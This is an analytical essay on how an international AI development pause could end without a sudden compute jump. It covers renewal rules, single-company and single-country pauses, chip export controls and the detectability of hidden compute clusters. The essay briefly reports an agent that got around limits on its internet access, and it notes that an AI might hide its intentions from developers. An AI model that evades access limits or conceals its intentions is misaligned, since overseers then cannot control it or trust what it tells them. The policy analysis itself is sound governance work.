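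MIRI's agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. The technical agency would normally end the pause by raising the training limits, but the United States and China would each have a veto, so either could keep the limits in place for the whole world. The vetoes are a strong protection against lifting the limits too early, but they give a country that is content with the pause no reason to end it. MIRI's limits on chips and research would at least make the jump smaller when the training limits rise.

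### A pause that nobody dares to end

If people kept extending a ban for fear of the jump, as Matthew Barnett worries they would, a pause might never end. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

Barnett also doubted that any developer could prove a new system safe, because the system might hide its intentions. And people who wanted a ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, could take over a pause that its supporters meant to be short. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

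He thought a long pause would deprive people of the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. As training became cheaper, governments would also need more and more surveillance to enforce the ban, perhaps eventually a global police state. The distrust this created might outlast the pause.

The halt on recombinant DNA experiments lasted about a year, while restrictions on human cloning remain in place. The moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and, within two months, exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Two years later a treaty banned all tests except those underground.

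Current American politics gives Barnett's worry some support. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar's party, the Democrats, won large majorities in both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Amodei would also let states set stricter rules than the federal government, so a state could keep its own restrictions after a national pause ended.

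Releasing the overhang in steps answers part of the argument. Legislators may well refuse a 1,000-fold jump, but they might accept a 2.2-fold step if they can call a halt after it. Barnett anticipated that society might restart very slowly and thought this could amount to an indefinite pause. That description seems too strong for a four-year release but fair for a 14-year one. Steps don't help if each one requires proof of safety that nobody can give. But people who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone want a pause to continue until somebody can give that proof.

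### A pause that ends too soon

Others fear that companies would force the pause to end early. A developer with idle chips and a better algorithm loses money every day it waits. Texas's environmental agency resumed its reviews of data-centre permits before the state's audit was complete, and far more money would depend on ending an AI pause.

Companies already tell investors about this conflict. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A gradual release might add to the pressure, because companies could spend the revenue from each step on lobbying for a faster release.

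Both fears are reasonable, and one doesn't offset the other. If commercial pressure ends the pause while the overhang is large, the ending will be close to a collapse. If the pause holds despite that pressure, the overhang keeps growing.

### End dates and renewal votes

A fixed end date protects against an indefinite pause, because the restrictions lapse even if politicians are afraid to lift them. But companies also know exactly when to have their chips and funding ready, so ending every restriction on that date will cause a jump.

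A renewal vote lets governments extend the pause if the evidence is bad, but the rule for what happens when they can't agree matters most. If the pause lapses without a vote, companies that want it to end need only block the renewal. If it continues until a majority votes to lift it, they and everyone else who wants it to end must win a vote. In an agreement between two countries, either country can end the pause if both must renew it, and either can keep it in place if both must agree to lift it.

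Setting a date for the first step would be better than setting one for the end of all restrictions. The cap would then rise at the agreed rate by default, which addresses Barnett's fear of a decision that nobody wants to make. An agency could delay a step for up to six months if it published its evidence, but a longer delay would need a vote. Raising the cap faster would need the consent of both countries, which gives some protection against commercial pressure.

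Governments could hold the cap still only rarely unless they also kept control of chips and research. In the 1,000-fold example, if potential effective compute grows 1.5 times a year, holding the cap still for a year delays the end of the release by about 16 months. If it triples each year, the delay is more than three years.

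## Pausing without control of all the world's computing

A gradual release, like most of the measures so far, assumes that governments control nearly all the chips and laboratories that matter. A real pause might cover only one company, one country, or the United States and China. Everyone outside it keeps accumulating chips and methods, and need not be consulted about when the pause ends.

### One company

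AI companies tried short pauses in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September it again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Associated Press reported. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

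Anthropic then put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

These pauses let a lot of work continue. OpenAI's September halt applied only to its most capable models. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay, UA.News reports. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, which should reduce how much of the delay it can make up.

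Rivals kept working too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week as OpenAI's second halt. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Postponing a training run gives a company no reason to turn away chips it has ordered. At the growth rates in the five-year example, the stock of chips grows by about 17% in six weeks and the efficiency of algorithms by about 14%, so Anthropic could start in January with about a third more potential effective compute than in November. Its share sale in November raised $81 billion, so it will not be short of money.

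An overhang of one third is too small to worry about. The delay matters more for Anthropic's position, because American companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart. Two such delays would use up most of a three-month lead. A company that stopped for five years would fall far behind, and if it also stopped buying chips, its rivals could buy them instead.

Outsiders also have no way to check a pause like this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The writer still believes something was delayed, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

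A company can still set an example. Amodei describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which Anthropic safety practices had attracted them, so that those companies would copy the practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks this works to some extent, but that Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that its racing encourages others to race. One company's example might persuade the rest of the industry to delay for six weeks, but is much less likely to persuade it to delay for five years, because the last company to stop would gain the most by carrying on.

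### One country

A government can make all the companies in its country stop at once. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is comparatively optimistic about domestic rules, though fairly pessimistic overall, and treats the international problems as harder. AI Futures Project also thinks starting with domestic regulation may be good, even though its Plan A scenario starts with an international deal.

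In Gan's main example, a country with a six-month lead could pause for 12 months before the follower caught up, because copying helps the follower less as the gap narrows.

The 12 months is an assumption, not a finding. The AI Futures Project guessed that the follower would be four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up, and Gan chose the speeds in his model to match. For the numbers to fit, copying has to supply 81% of the follower's progress at first. Nobody has measured the real share. If the follower does more of its own research, it catches up sooner:

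| Share of the follower's initial progress from copying | Its own research capacity (leader = 1) | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The last row shows a follower with as much compute as the leader. It needs less than six months because it repeats the leader's progress with more chips than the leader had at that stage. The 4.4-month figure is for a follower that copies nothing, so one that also copied would be faster. Both figures depend on Gan's usual assumptions about compute growth and the pace of research.

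Twelve months looks generous for China. In Plan A's figures, China has a tenth of America's computing power before the deal. If both countries used the same share of their computing power for research, China would have about 0.32 of America's research capacity under Gan's square-root rule. That falls between the second and third rows, which corresponds to roughly eight to nine months.

A country that pauses alone also has a reason to want an overhang. Suppose the leader pauses for three years but keeps accumulating chips. In Gan's model, the follower passes it after one year, but the leader restarts with so much computing that it does the remaining work in 3.6 months instead of 18 and still finishes first. Gan does not work out what happens if the leader also freezes its chips, but under his equations the leader would finish 54 months after the pause began and the follower after 48.

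A chip freeze does the most to prevent a jump, but a country that adopted one alone could lose the race. I expect any government pausing by itself to refuse a freeze for this reason. Even with stored chips, a leader that paused alone would lose to a follower with equal compute, which would finish after about 20 months, long before the leader restarted.

A short pause may still be worthwhile. In Gan's model, a 12-month halt in which the leader does safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the leader spends the year serving customers instead, the chance is 71%. But these figures assume that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 94% even if the leader does safety research during the halt.

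### Slowing the follower with chip controls

A leader can gain time by holding its rival back. On 16 November 2026 the United States released a rule against renting advanced computing to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. Suppliers now need an American licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing. The limit also covers companies based in Russia and 20 other countries.

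The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed used earlier for the training cap, that many chips would take 39 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but about a century to reach 10²⁷, roughly the size of Astra's run. So the rule does not restrict small experiments, but it makes it very hard to rent enough computing in one place for a frontier run.

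The rule also covers chips already in place. If a foreign data centre later starts renting them to restricted clients, it needs a new authorisation, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such clients have 90 days to get a licence.

Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the short-term effect of the new measures a "total lockdown" but said they had made everyone more determined to switch to Chinese chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, predicts that the shift will become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together.

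The Chinese companies' statements show that the switch is under way, but not that it will succeed. American export controls began in 2022, and China was still severely short of chips in May 2026. If the switch succeeds, a later pause will be harder to arrange, because the United States will have lost much of its control over China's chip supply and more of the world's chips will come from factories whose records only China can open.

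The time gained is also fairly short. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months to the 12 months, while halving the rate at which it copies the leader adds 2.9 months. Better security at American labs may therefore gain more time than chip controls, and it gives China no extra reason to build chip factories.

### The United States and China together

A 12-month joint pause is only slightly safer than a pause by the leader alone. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 27% if both countries pause and 29% if only the leader does. The main benefit of a joint pause is that it can last longer. Two years lowers the chance to about 7%, and three years to about 2%, if both sides keep to the pause and the first to finish afterwards ends the danger. If the first to finish does not end the danger, the chance with a two-year pause is 79%.

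Joint control would also remove one country's reason to keep an overhang as insurance. Both countries could freeze chips at the same time, and each could inspect factories that the other's export rules cannot reach.

Other countries would still own chips. In Plan A's figures, they hold 12% of the world's computing power before the deal. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 12% of which would be about 2.4 million. That is far more than Astra used, though the chips have many owners. In Plan A's scenario, the world's computing power keeps growing, and other countries' share reaches 45% by 2040.

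The two governments could do much to keep that share from growing by refusing to supply chips or the machines for making them, since very few other companies could replace those supplies. The new American rule is a small example. It requires chip factories and packaging companies to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the chip's designer is on an approved or authorised list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Even some designers in friendly countries, notably Israel, face immediate disruption.

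Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions. A joint threat from the two largest economies would be hard to ignore. But a country that already has 100,000 chips can keep using them without new supplies, and its researchers can keep improving their algorithms. The coalition would have to persuade it to register those chips before better algorithms make them more useful for training, perhaps by offering access to the best existing models in return.

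Secret projects inside the two countries are a separate problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Finding where chips are is harder than finding who owns them. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for the largest data centres.

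### Nearly every country

For a pause that almost every state has joined, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the remaining work into three tasks: stopping violations at registered sites, keeping new chips out of unregistered sites, and finding existing hidden chips. They ask which task fails first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

Registered sites remain manageable, because inspectors monitor each chip and can cut the power if they are unsure what it is doing. Enforcement gets more expensive as more owners become able to break the rules, but it remains possible. Tracking new chips also keeps working as long as only a few factories can make them.

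Efforts to find hidden chips fail first. Large data centres stand out because of their cooling equipment and power use, but the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

| Hidden site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers, which are rare on a building this small | Between 335 and 1,325 data centres, plus some factories |
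| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Perhaps thousands of data centres, plus hotels and cold stores |
| 100 H100s | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of American businesses |

In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. If somebody did, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

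The 10,000 figure comes mainly from that one test on public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. The paper also doesn't cover what governments would do about a site once they found it, or how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

### The smallest limit that governments could enforce

In practice, governments can forbid only training runs that need a site large enough for inspectors to find. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit. MIRI would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban it above 10²⁵. Anthony Aguirre's proposal and a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others both set the limit at 10²⁷.

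At the chip speed used earlier, about 79,000 H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, 790 could reach 10²⁵ and 79 could reach 10²⁴. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding the largest of these clusters and little chance of finding the other two. MIRI's limit would still bind every registered data centre, which together hold nearly all the chips, but nobody could be confident that no secret project had crossed it.

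Better algorithms then make the problem worse, because the limit has to fall to hold capability constant and inspectors have to find smaller clusters. The table shows how long the limit stays enforceable, using the formula from the hardwired pause and starting from 10²⁷ FLOP, which would stop development at about today's frontier.

| Inspectors find every cluster above | Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
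|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Not enforceable | Not enforceable | Not enforceable |
| 10,000 H100s | 5.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 10.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 100 H100s | 16.5 years | 6.1 years | 3.7 years |

A five-year halt is therefore just about enforceable if inspectors find every cluster above 10,000 H100s and research restrictions hold efficiency gains to 1.5 times a year. If efficiency triples each year, inspectors have to find clusters of about 330 H100s by the end. The table assumes that a cheater can train for a year without anyone reporting it, so whistleblowers would make a halt easier to enforce in every case.

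If ten sites of 1,000 chips can train a model together as well as one site of 10,000, inspectors can't rely on finding a single large building. So far, training across many sites works only far below frontier scale. It also requires more staff and more traffic between buildings, which gives investigators more to notice. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-communication training methods to keep improving, and research restrictions would have to cover them. An agreement should also limit the total number of missing chips, not just the size of each site.

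### Does a pause need worldwide surveillance?

Critics argue that only intrusive worldwide surveillance could enforce a pause, because anyone with enough chips could break it. Supporters reply that governments only need to control the chip factories and the large clusters, which means a few dozen factories and perhaps a thousand data centres. Inspecting a site such as a TSMC plant does not involve collecting information about people's private lives.

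The table suggests that both are right, at different dates. As long as a violation takes tens of thousands of chips, governments can concentrate on buildings that use as much power as a small town. Once it takes only a few hundred, millions of ordinary businesses could be responsible, and governments would have to search them or accept that they might miss a violation. Once it takes only one home computer, the critics' description is accurate.

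The first stage could last for decades, as supporters sometimes suggest, only if algorithmic progress were very slow. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 each year and inspectors can find clusters of 1,000 H100s, the stage lasts about 11 years. Governments can lengthen it by slowing research and retiring chips before they go missing. They can also start with a limit closer to the frontier, though this permits stronger models.

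Even a limited pause would be useful, which critics often overlook. Five years of enforceable pause might be enough for a lot of safety research. Governments could decide in advance to begin the gradual release when the clusters they need to find become too small to detect without surveillance of homes. Writing that condition into the agreement would also reassure people who fear that temporary inspections will become permanent and spread to private homes.

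The worst choice would be to let the period end without a decision. Governments would then keep honest companies under a strict limit while secret projects exceeded it, and the people most willing to break the rules would have the strongest models.

### No overhang, or a slow one

Avoiding overhang altogether would mean freezing chips and ideas everywhere, including in laboratories that nobody knows about. Even a treaty signed by nearly every country could not do that. A more realistic aim is to keep the overhang small or make it slow to use.

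Most of the overhang is in registered chips, and freezing chips and slowing research keep that part small. A hidden cluster accounts for much less, but no schedule for ending the pause applies to it. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, 10,000 hidden H100s could then do the work of 2.4 million today, about ten times the earlier estimate for Astra. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, they could do the work of only 76,000.

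A secret group with 1,000 H100s would need about 79 years to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run today. After five years of research at the usual pace, it could get the same result in four months. If governments had held progress to 1.5 times a year, the group would still need about ten years, and its chips would probably wear out first.
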